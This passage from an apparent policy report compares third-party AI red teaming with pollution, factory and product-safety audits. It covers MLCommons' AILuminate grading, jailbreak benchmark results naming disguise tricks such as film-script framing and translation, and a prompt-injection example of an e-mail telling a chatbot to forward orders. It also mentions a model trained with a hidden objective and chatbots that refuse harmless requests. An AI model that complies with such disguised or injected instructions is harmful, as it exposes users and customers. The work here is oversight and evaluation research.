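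Pollution was also lower at the plants in the reformed system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations less than at the control plants. A few very dirty control plants account for part of this effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28% fall, but that figure is not in the article's main text.

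The reductions in pollution came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. In the AI red teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, no developer held back a model because of the findings, so greater honesty from testers might not have changed much.

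### Four reforms in one package

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, they can conclude that the package of reforms made reports more truthful and lowered pollution. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who paid, because the auditors of the reformed plants also had no client to please, earned nearly twice the usual fee and faced random checks. The higher fee may have mattered simply because it covered the cost of taking samples.

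Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to work together. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money and still invent readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would attract clients despite the checks. The sample was too small to test each part separately. The best evidence on a single part is that when pay for accuracy began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group relative to the control group. That comparison depends on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed.

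AI researchers have sometimes drawn a simpler lesson from the experiment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for third-party AI audits, presents it as showing that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool of funds distributed by the government. But the experiment's researchers had raised the money, and the pool was only one of the four changes.

Under Gujarat's later policy, software has randomly assigned auditors across the state since 2015, but the plants still pay a fixed cost, according to J-PAL. J-PAL's description of the scheme does not mention repeat measurements, which Duflo and colleagues considered important for preventing side payments. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted random assignment in national rules but left the fees to later guidelines. One clause in those rules still refers to audits that a project's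 owner assigns.

The study covers two years in one industry-heavy state, and the engineering colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked. It also had an advantage that AI red teaming lacks, since soot is a physical quantity with a legal limit, and a second team can measure it at the same chimney with the same equipment.

### Factory audits and the effect of training

Inspections of working conditions provide a larger but weaker body of evidence. Brands use them to check suppliers for child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

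In audits of the same factory over time, auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 0.6 fewer against an average of 6.5. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, so about four courses made as much difference as a change of payer. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations.

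Nobody repeated these inspections, so a longer list of violations could reflect either better detection or more nit-picking. Something else at the factory may also have changed when the payer did. Short and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such hidden causes, and they call for randomised experiments.

The effect of payment looks small compared with the change in Gujarat, possibly because brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so suppliers probably had less chance to shop for a lenient auditor. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only weak evidence that who chooses the assessor matters more than who pays.

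### Assigning red teamers and pooling their fees

AI companies still decide most of the terms of outside testing. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe evaluations that happen when a leading developer opts in or commissions and pays for them. They propose a mandatory pooled fund and a committee to assign evaluators. A trial could show whether such a system produces better tests.

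There are too few leading developers for a randomised trial, but there are plenty of companies with customer-service chatbots. The organisers could randomly divide these companies into four groups:

| | The company pays the tester | A pooled fund pays the tester |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the tester | The usual arrangement | Shows the effect of payment |
| The organisers assign the tester | Shows the effect of choice | Combines both changes |

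Every tester should get the same fee, hours, access and instructions. Otherwise the trial would combine the effects of several causes, as the Gujarat experiment did. The fee must cover thorough work. The trial also needs several rounds, because a tester who goes easy on a client is usually hoping for another contract. Assigned testers might hope for other work from the same company, a conflict that *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out. The organisers could adopt the restrictions on non-audit services and the disclosure of financial ties that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends.

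Random assignment creates practical difficulties. For tests inside AI companies, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions vetting, supervised workspaces and company-managed devices. Standard contracts would reduce the work of setting up each test. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an assigned auditor for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, but returning auditors seemed to find less in the factory audits. Changing testers after two rounds would be a reasonable compromise.

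A trial that relies on volunteers could also underestimate the benefit of independent testers. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit audits, whereas a company that volunteers its chatbot may already want an honest report. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring companies to take part, and a large buyer could require the same of its suppliers.

### Checking the testers' work

The organisers would need an equivalent of the repeat measurements. They could plant known flaws in a copy of each chatbot, much as researchers did with card-industry scanners, and count how many each tester reported. If they also logged every attack, they could tell whether a tester never found an unreported flaw or found it and left it out.

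In a trial about conflicts of interest, a company has little reason to hide a flaw that somebody else planted, so its tester would feel little pressure to omit it. The planted flaws should therefore look like ordinary ones, and the company should not know which they are. The company's score should also count towards something it wants, such as a contract.

The flaws must also change from test to test. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Automated testers can repeat such a test, but a human team that has learned the answer cannot, so a trial of paid human testers would need a large stock of flaws.

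A second team could instead look for real flaws in the same chatbot. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this approach alongside planted flaws. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the first team reports 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including six of the first team's. The estimated total is 20, so the first team reported about 60% of them and four remain undiscovered. The estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently. If both find mainly the easy flaws, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will overstate the share of flaws the first team found.

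The second team also needs to know what counts as a flaw. In place of a legal limit, the organisers could specify, for example, that the chatbot fails if a stated set of attacks extracts any part of another customer's address more than once in 1,000 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* similarly recommends that red teaming estimate a quantity the threat model defines in advance.

Even then, honest teams will disagree. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), results can depend on who is on the red team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) found that the choice of red team or technique greatly affected how discriminatory a model appeared. So a gap between one tester's report and a second team's would not prove that the first tester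 was lenient. A consistent gap between randomly assigned groups would be much better evidence.

Repeating an attack once is not enough either. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 automated attacks on one unchanging target. Claude fully exploited it in only 61% of its runs, partly because overloaded servers cut some short, so a single repeat could easily have missed a flaw that was there. The study recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, which is practical because an automated attack takes only minutes. The chatbot must stay unchanged between the original test and the repeats.

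The trial could be smaller than Gujarat's. Suppose each chatbot has ten planted flaws, and testers report 50% of them under one arrangement and 65% under the other. If results within a chatbot are moderately correlated (0.3), about 62 chatbots per arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The four-group design could use the same 124 chatbots to estimate the average effects of choice and payment. Testing whether choice and payment reinforce each other, as Duflo and colleagues would expect, would take about 500 chatbots if the extra effect were equally large. The trial would need more chatbots if a few testing firms did most of the testing, because each firm's habits would affect many results.

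Six months later, the organisers should attack the companies' live chatbots, with permission, to see whether they have become harder to break. This would be equivalent to Gujarat's final pollution survey. Customers would be no safer if independent testers reported more flaws but the companies did not fix them.

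## The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons: AI developers define tests and grades

Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for soot, but no comparable limit exists for a chatbot's harmful answers, so somebody has to decide what to test for and how many failures are too many. Two industry bodies have taken on parts of this job. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published a definition of red teaming in 2023. MLCommons, a consortium that benchmarks AI systems, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. AI developers take part in both, much as antivirus vendors helped write the rules for testing antivirus software.

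### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to the Forum, members' fees fund it and their representatives sit on its board. It has the US tax status of a trade association but says it does not lobby.

Members of the Forum must have a "frontier" model, meaning one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Customers, universities and red teaming firms therefore have no vote, whereas testing labs in AMTSO can block a standard. The Forum concentrates on severe risks, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its work would be little help to a retailer whose chatbot leaks addresses.

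The founders and several philanthropic donors also put more than $10 million into a fund for independent safety research, mainly on new evaluations and red teaming techniques. An outside institute was to run the fund with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies. The fund could pay for research that embarrasses the founders, but it also gives AI companies some influence over which independent researchers get money.

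### A definition without a pass mark

The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The definition is usefully broad because it covers data and surrounding software as well as the model, so a red team that followed it would have reason to try the retailer's e-mail route. It also describes testing as a cycle in which developers fix problems and test again.

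Most of the paper consists of four case studies:

| Developer | What it tested | Who or what did the probing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | GPT-4, then the Bing chatbot built on it | More than 20 of its own specialists, then more than 50 in weekly rounds |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 41 researchers and professionals it recruited |
| Google DeepMind | A version of its Gopher model | Another language model, which produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies |
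| Anthropic | Whether its model could help with a biological attack | Biosecurity experts, for more than 150 hours over six months |

Anthropic gave its expert testers the most help, teaching them how to jailbreak the model and letting them work without the monitoring that ordinary users face. Google DeepMind's exercise needed no human attackers. The definition covers both exercises, and it would also cover one employee spending an afternoon typing questions from a prepared list.

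The paper does not specify how much effort a red team should make, whether its members should be independent of the developer, what the developer must publish, or which findings should stop a release. None of the case studies mentions a delayed release, though OpenAI acknowledged that some risks remained in GPT-4. These gaps benefit developers, who can all truthfully say that they red team their models.

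The Forum had a fair reason not to set a common pass mark, since the four exercises in its paper measured different things and could not have supported one. It presented the paper as a guide to the range of techniques in use, and Anthropic's case study calls red teaming "presently more art than science".

A developers' definition matters most once governments or codes of practice adopt it, and there is little evidence that they have. President Biden's executive order, which described red teaming as a "structured testing effort", came out six days after the Forum's paper. The wording is similar, but officials must have drafted most of the order earlier, and both documents could have drawn on the same discussions. Feffer and colleagues called the order's description "strikingly vague".

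### From definitions to thresholds

The Forum has since come closer to addressing what counts as too dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists six reports from July 2024 to June 2025. The first covered early best practices for safety evaluations, and later ones covered capability assessment and thresholds, the points at which a developer should take stronger precautions. A threshold can work like a pass mark, but each developer still sets its own thresholds.

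One of the six, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, classifies the tests that developers run before release. Shared names for tests help because a regulator can't compare two developers' reports if each uses "red teaming" to mean something different. The taxonomy draws on published research and on experts from across the Forum. For a similar taxonomy of biological tests, the Forum also consulted outside biologists and AI researchers, though outsiders who advise on a document can't veto it.

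The Forum's most practical achievement may be an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, they share information about flaws such as new jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a warning can protect millions of users before criminals learn the technique. But the Forum has not published the full agreement, and the information goes to members first. The retailer would learn that somebody had broken the model behind its chatbot only if the developer chose to tell it.

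### How AILuminate works

Buyers in 2024 had little basis for comparing models' safety. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used to evaluate leading models. In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark that gives every model the same kind of test. MLCommons president Peter Mattson said companies "have no standardized way of evaluating product safety" (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024).

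MLCommons grew out of a project that measured the speed of AI hardware. Its board has members from universities and from small and large companies, and sponsors help fund AILuminate. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists the organisations whose people have worked on it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but also Stanford, Oxford, RAND and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk. MLCommons' partner, the AI Verify Foundation, belongs to a Singaporean government agency.

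*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) names the employers of almost all its contributors, but OWASP's red teaming guide does not. Of the three chairs, Mattson works at Google and the other two work at universities. The working group settled design questions, such as which hazards to include, by consensus. That gives every participant some power to block decisions, and developers can afford to send the most people.

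The test has three stages:

1. MLCommons sends the model 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. Some come from a naive user who asks directly for something harmful, and others from a user who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.
2. A group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules. People check a small sample.
3. MLCommons converts the share of rule-breaking answers into an overall grade and a grade for each hazard.

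Five of the hazards involve physical harm: violence, sex crimes, the sexual abuse of children, self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, infringement of copyright and similar rights, and non-violent crimes such as fraud. The last two, pornography and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. Bias is not included, though a group at MLCommons has been working on a test for it.

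The rules for specialised advice are a clear example of checklist drift, in which a category moves away from the harm behind it. Judges look for a disclaimer and ignore whether medical, legal, financial or electoral advice is accurate. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose can pass if it adds "consult a doctor", and it can fail if it correctly tells a voter when the polls close but omits a warning. The rule probably exists because a model can check for a disclaimer far more easily than it can check medicine, and no company needed to lobby for it.

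Developers can practise on a separate set of 12,000 prompts, a tenth of which MLCommons has made public. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers can't train their models on it. But many models run only on their developers' servers, so MLCommons has to send the official prompts there to run the test. It holds other prompts in reserve to detect models that have learned the old ones, and it may permanently ban a developer that breaks its rules.

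The judges are secret too, because a developer that knew them could use them as a filter in its product and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't completely safe. This is a good reason, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the judges grade accurately.

MLCommons strictly limits how companies advertise their grades. If a retailer adds its own instructions to a model with a good grade, it must present the resulting chatbot as untested. This rule is sensible because AILuminate covers general-purpose chatbots and single questions, so it would not show whether the retailer's version obeys instructions hidden in a customer's e-mail.

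### "Good" compared with what

Four of the five grades compare a model with a reference. To set it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models among those that are small and fairly open, and uses the worse of their two scores. If $S$ is the tested model's share of rule-breaking answers and $S_{ref}$ is the reference's, the grade depends on

$$S^*=\frac{S}{S_{ref}}.$$

A model is graded Very Good if $S^*$ is at most 0.5, Good between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair from 1.5 up to 3, and Poor at 3 or above. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, 0.1% of answers, or 12 out of 12,000.

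The reference model can be fairly unsafe. On MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for a later test with the same scale, a grade of Good covers models that break the rules in 7.7% to 23.1% of their answers. The reference model must therefore have broken the rules in about 15.4% of its answers. Suppose the retailer's chatbot is tested and breaks the rules in 10% of its answers. The table shows its grade against that reference and three invented ones, and its result under an invented fixed limit of 1%.

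| Reference model's rate | Chatbot's rate divided by the reference's | Grade | Under a fixed limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 | Very Good | Fail |
| 15.4% | 0.65 | Good | Fail |
| 5% | 2 | Fair | Fail |
| 3% | 3.3 | Poor | Fail |

The chatbot is the same in every row. If 1,000 customers a year made requests like those in the test, about 100 would get a harmful answer whether the grade on the certificate was Very Good or Poor. The grade only compares the chatbot with its rivals. The retailer still has to decide whether 100 harmful answers are acceptable, which depends heavily on whether they are insults or instructions for making nerve gas.

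Relative grading also means the industry as a whole can't fail. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, the formula guarantees that at least two small, open models earn Good or better. This would be true even if every model on the market were dangerous.

Averaging can also hide a serious failure. A model that gave a harmful answer to every prompt about one hazard and to none about the other 11 would break the rules 8.3% of the time. Under the cut-offs on the results page, its overall grade would be Good. Its grade for that hazard would be Poor, but a purchasing department that reads only the overall grade would miss it.

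Ghosh and colleagues have reasonable arguments for their system. They expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard without a new negotiation. Nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate of harmful answers, and buyers could not use a fixed limit to choose between models if every model failed it. The automated judges also wrongly flag many harmless answers, but comparing a model with the reference reduces the effect of these errors because the judges make the same mistakes about both.

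It doesn't remove the effect, though. Suppose the reference model truly breaks the rules 2% of the time and another model does so 10% of the time. That is five times as often, so the second model should be graded Poor. If the judges also wrongly flag a tenth of the harmless answers from both, the measured rates become 11.8% and 19%. The ratio falls to 1.6 and the grade rises to Fair. False alarms like these pull every model's result towards the reference's, which helps the worst models most. They also make Excellent very hard to reach, since a model that never gave a harmful answer would miss that grade if it had 13 false alarms.

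MLCommons could keep its grades for comparing models and add fixed limits for the most serious hazards. Developers would probably accept a strict limit on help with nerve gas more readily than one on copyright violations.

### Scores under attack

AILuminate leaves out skilled attackers, and Ghosh and colleagues say that an attacker who adapted to a particular model would get many more harmful answers. In a small study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval built a tool that revises its prompts after each attempt. Its success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

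In October 2025 MLCommons released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, version 0.5. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) gave 39 text models 1,200 harmful prompts, first unaltered and then disguised with a series of known tricks, such as presenting the request as a film script or translating it into a language in which models have had little safety training. They also ran a smaller test, with only two tricks, on five models that accept images as well as text.

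| | Text models | Models that also accept images |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 39 | 5 |
| Acceptable answers to the plain prompts | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Acceptable answers to the disguised prompts | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Fall, in percentage points | 19.8 | 25.3 |
| Models whose grade fell | 35 | 3 |

Every text model did worse under attack. Six of them dropped two grades, and none scored better than Good.

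The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The benchmark uses a single AI judge, which Goel and colleagues checked on 921 examples. The judge passed 17.1% of the harmful answers and flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. At that rate, even perfectly safe models would appear to break the rules 29.7% of the time, but on plain prompts the models averaged only 20.1%. The judge must therefore flag fewer acceptable answers on plain prompts than it did in the check, which used disguised ones. Part of the 20-point fall could come from these extra false alarms on disguised prompts. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not accurate enough for a finished benchmark.

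The benchmark gives each trick equal weight, which has the opposite effect. If two of 20 tricks work 80% of the time and the other 18 work 20% of the time, the average is 26%, which would earn a Fair. A real attacker would soon settle on the two most effective tricks and succeed 80% of the time. Goel and colleagues recognise that weak tricks dilute the score, and they say the grades are not an assessment of risk. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* more boldly presented the draft as "a new standard for measuring AI security".

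### Bad news without names

MLCommons published a result that must have been unwelcome to its members. Google, Meta and Nvidia all release open models, and Goel and colleagues drew most of their sample from a public ranking of the top 100 open models, so members' products were very probably among the 39 tested. MLCommons could have made its members look better by choosing easier attacks or withholding the scores. That it did neither is real evidence against the idea that its members have simply captured it.

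It would be stronger if the results named the models. MLCommons' policy is to test unfinished benchmarks only on open models and to report the results anonymously, so it did not test the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and no company had to explain a bad grade. The retailer cannot use the results to choose a model. Goel and colleagues themselves argue that developers need public measurements to profit from being secure, and anonymous scores do not provide them.

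The original AILuminate did name models. MLCommons picked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first round, whether or not they wanted a grade, because the public was most interested in them. Other companies that sponsored the work could choose whether to take part, so one that expected a poor grade could stay out.

MLCommons planned to publish a full jailbreak benchmark in early 2026, with secret prompts and public scores, but its website still presents the 2025 draft. Meanwhile, several outsiders have published results that name the models tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no general jailbreak for Claude Fable 5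 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

A cost in dollars, like Visa's $25,000 threshold for card terminals, is an absolute measure that buyers can compare with what an attacker stands to gain. But FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard is also relative in one respect, because it consists entirely of defences that some developers already use. If no developer had an adequate defence against an attack, the standard would not require one.

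Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 reports on named models by November 2026. In its test of jailbreaks for chemical weapons, a single attempt broke GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. Gray Swan sells AI security services, so it has its own interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but its reports show that naming companies is feasible.

### Narrow tests and self-written rules

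Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* criticises AILuminate and similar benchmarks for testing one message at a time, which it says understates the risk from persistent attackers. In its tests, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% over a conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. Cisco sells AI security products, and its conclusion is more one-sided than its figures, which show Amazon's Nova Lite doing 35 points better in conversations. The figures do support the narrower claim that a grade for single messages is a poor guide to longer conversations. MLCommons accepts this limit and has listed longer conversations among its plans since the first version of AILuminate.

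Another weakness is that AILuminate counts only harmful answers. A chatbot that refused every request would earn an Excellent, even though it couldn't tell the retailer's customers where their orders were. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a rival index on 1 December that also measures whether models answer harmless questions and whether common attacks can overcome their refusals.

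Twelve grades may also contain less information than they appear to. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three underlying traits explained most of the differences: how readily a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions could reproduce the full score. AILuminate's hazards may overlap in the same way, since scores for 11 of the 12 fell by similar amounts in the jailbreak test. Separate grades are still worthwhile because they can reveal a model that is safe in general but fails badly on one hazard, which is the exception a buyer most needs to know about.

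Benchmarks usually lose their value once most models score near the top. AILuminate partly avoids this because its reference gets harder to beat as models improve. But if the best models all gave harmful answers to only a handful of prompts in 12,000, the differences between them would mostly reflect the judges' mistakes, and MLCommons would need harder prompts. Mattson said at the launch that "this is just the beginning", according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024).

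Both bodies let developers help define the tests they will take. Ghosh and colleagues list the lack of a public comment period as one of AILuminate's limitations. Even OWASP's disputed 2017 draft had a comment period. MLCommons can reply that anyone may join its working group and that universities hold two of its three chairs. The Forum has a weaker reply because only its members control it, but it can fairly say that they know the most about frontier models and that governments remain free to write stricter rules.

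Three of the Frontier Model Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, The Information reported in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The proposed body is based on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA, however, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties.

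## AIUC-1 and Underwriters Laboratories: insurers behind the standard

If a chatbot with a good grade harms somebody, an insurer that covered it might have to pay, but the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons would not. Insurers therefore have a reason to care whether tests work, and for that reason fire insurers in the 1890s funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is now trying something similar with AI agents. It owns a standard called AIUC-1, tests agents against it, issues the certificates and arranges insurance.

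### Fire insurers pay for a laboratory

William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Electric light was still new, and insurers had little idea which equipment was safe. In 1894 two insurers' associations gave Merrill money for a small testing laboratory, which took the name Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901.

Suppose a factory sells 10,000 lamp sockets and one in 1,000 starts a fire that costs an insurer $5,000. The insurers lose $50,000, while the factory may lose a few customers if anyone traces the fires to its sockets. An insurer would pay a few hundred dollars for a test that caught the fault, and would have no reason to want the factory to pass.

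UL also charged manufacturers, and in the 1900s it began selling them labels for products that had passed its tests. Its inspectors visited factories to check that later batches matched the sample. By the late 1910s the label fees covered UL's costs, so the companies it assessed were funding it. It probably stayed strict partly because the fire insurers' national board remained involved for decades, and partly because the people who relied on the label were often insurers and building inspectors, who saw what burned. Shoppers who glanced at TRUSTe's seal had no such feedback. UL's link with insurers has since weakened, and in 2024 its commercial testing business went public on the New York Stock Exchange.

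It is harder to show that the mark made people safer. Electrical goods became safer over the twentieth century, but wiring codes and materials also improved. In September 2023, New York City began requiring e-bikes and their batteries sold there to meet UL standards. Deaths in lithium-ion battery fires fell from 18 that year to six in 2024. But the number of fires hardly changed, and the city was also running a safety campaign, so the requirement may explain only part of the drop in deaths.

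UL has also made serious mistakes. In the 1960s it listed aluminium wiring for homes, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission later found that homes wired with aluminium before 1972 were 55 times as likely as copper-wired homes to have a connection reach fire-hazard conditions. In 1980 the owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a large maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had obtained many of its UL listings through deception. Funding from insurers did not keep UL from listing products whose manufacturer had cheated on the tests.

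### Who wrote AIUC-1

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 after raising $15 million. Fortune (2025) reported that one of its investors, Nat Friedman, had run GitHub when customers were wary of its AI coding assistant because of legal risks. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, expected agents to create more liability than earlier software because they are sold as doing the work themselves.

In a KPMG press release, AIUC says the standard was developed with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, and that its consortium includes more than 250 security leaders from large companies. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer belongs to the consortium, lists Salesforce, Oracle, Databricks and JP Morgan among the members. The first three sell AI products, while JP Morgan, as a bank, is more likely to buy them. Buyers therefore seem to have more influence here than in AMTSO,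 where they share a voting group with antivirus vendors.

AIUC still controls AIUC-1 and calls it a standard on its own authority. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, cautions that a single small company drives the initiative. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas certifiers for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, need accreditation from an outside body.

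### What a certified agent goes through

The July 2026 edition has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reproduces them. Six call for tests at least every three months. The examples below show what each of those six could mean for the retailer's chatbot.

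| What the tests cover | Example |
|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | A complaint e-mail contains a hidden instruction to forward orders |
| Harmful outputs, including bias | The chatbot insults a customer with a foreign name |
| Outputs outside its job | It gives medical advice |
| Risks that the company has defined | It reveals that a customer bought a surprise gift |
| Hallucinations | It invents a refund rule |
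| Misuse of tools | It issues a refund it has no authority to give |

This is a much broader set of tests than AILuminate's single questions, and it applies to the finished agent instead of the model underneath.

AIUC-1's requirements on the worst harms are the weakest. To prevent misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a company must "implement or document" guardrails. It could apparently comply by describing guardrails its model supplier already has. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what testing was done for the safety and society requirements, because documents alone can satisfy some of them.

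The requirements also set no maximum failure rate for any of the tests. The notes for *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from the auditing firm Schellman, present the tests as pass or fail, but without a published threshold, a buyer cannot tell how many failures an agent can have and still pass.

AIUC's tests include more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Mindgard recommends its own red teaming product there, but it fairly points out that many of the scenarios are variations on one attack. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 could expose the retailer's leak of an address, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance on each attempt. One round of testing would catch the leak about 10% of the time, and four quarterly rounds about 33% of the time. Mindgard says human red teamers typically supplement the automated tests, and they might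 do better.

According to Schellman, AIUC first helps a company close the gaps between its practices and the standard, then runs the technical tests. An auditor then examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews everything and issues the certificate. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice. AIUC both advises companies and tests their agents, so its testers judge an agent that their colleagues helped prepare. The standard itself requires companies to appoint third-party testers and keep records of the testers' independence.

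A certificate lasts 12 months, with tests every quarter. The quarterly tests partly address a weakness of card-industry certificates, because an agent that changes the day after a test can go unexamined for three months instead of a year. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model, a new tool or a change in an agent's permissions should prompt a new assessment. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test.

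### Auditors and certified companies

Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November. A company seeking a certificate chooses among such firms and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company could certify its safest agent and let customers assume the certificate covers the others. He tells buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

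ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to get certified. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to hold the certificate, and KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms. Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it. The certificate plainly has marketing value. These are established companies, as TRUSTe's first members were, so a good record among them would be weak evidence about later applicants.

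In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry of assured providers. This makes the certificates easier to find, but it is not an independent endorsement, since AIUC lists the alliance as one of the standard's developers.

There seems to be no published comparison of attacks on certified and uncertified agents.

### The accountants' joint offering

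In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the much better-known AICPA, the professional body of American certified public accountants. The AICPA already owns the criteria for SOC 2, an examination in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over customer data. Software buyers routinely ask for a SOC 2 report before signing a contract.

The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes an offering that combines the two assessments. A SOC 2 examination might check whether the supplier of the retailer's chatbot removes former employees' access to the order database, while AIUC-1 would test whether the chatbot itself discloses the orders. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. According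 to the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, it is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

SOC 2 also has a problem with auditors being paid by the companies they audit. The Journal of Accountancy reported concerns that a few small accounting firms could sign off on large numbers of cheap reports. "You just know it's a template," said Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, who described reports that were identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, but the AICPA, which publishes the journal, had little to gain from printing the complaint.

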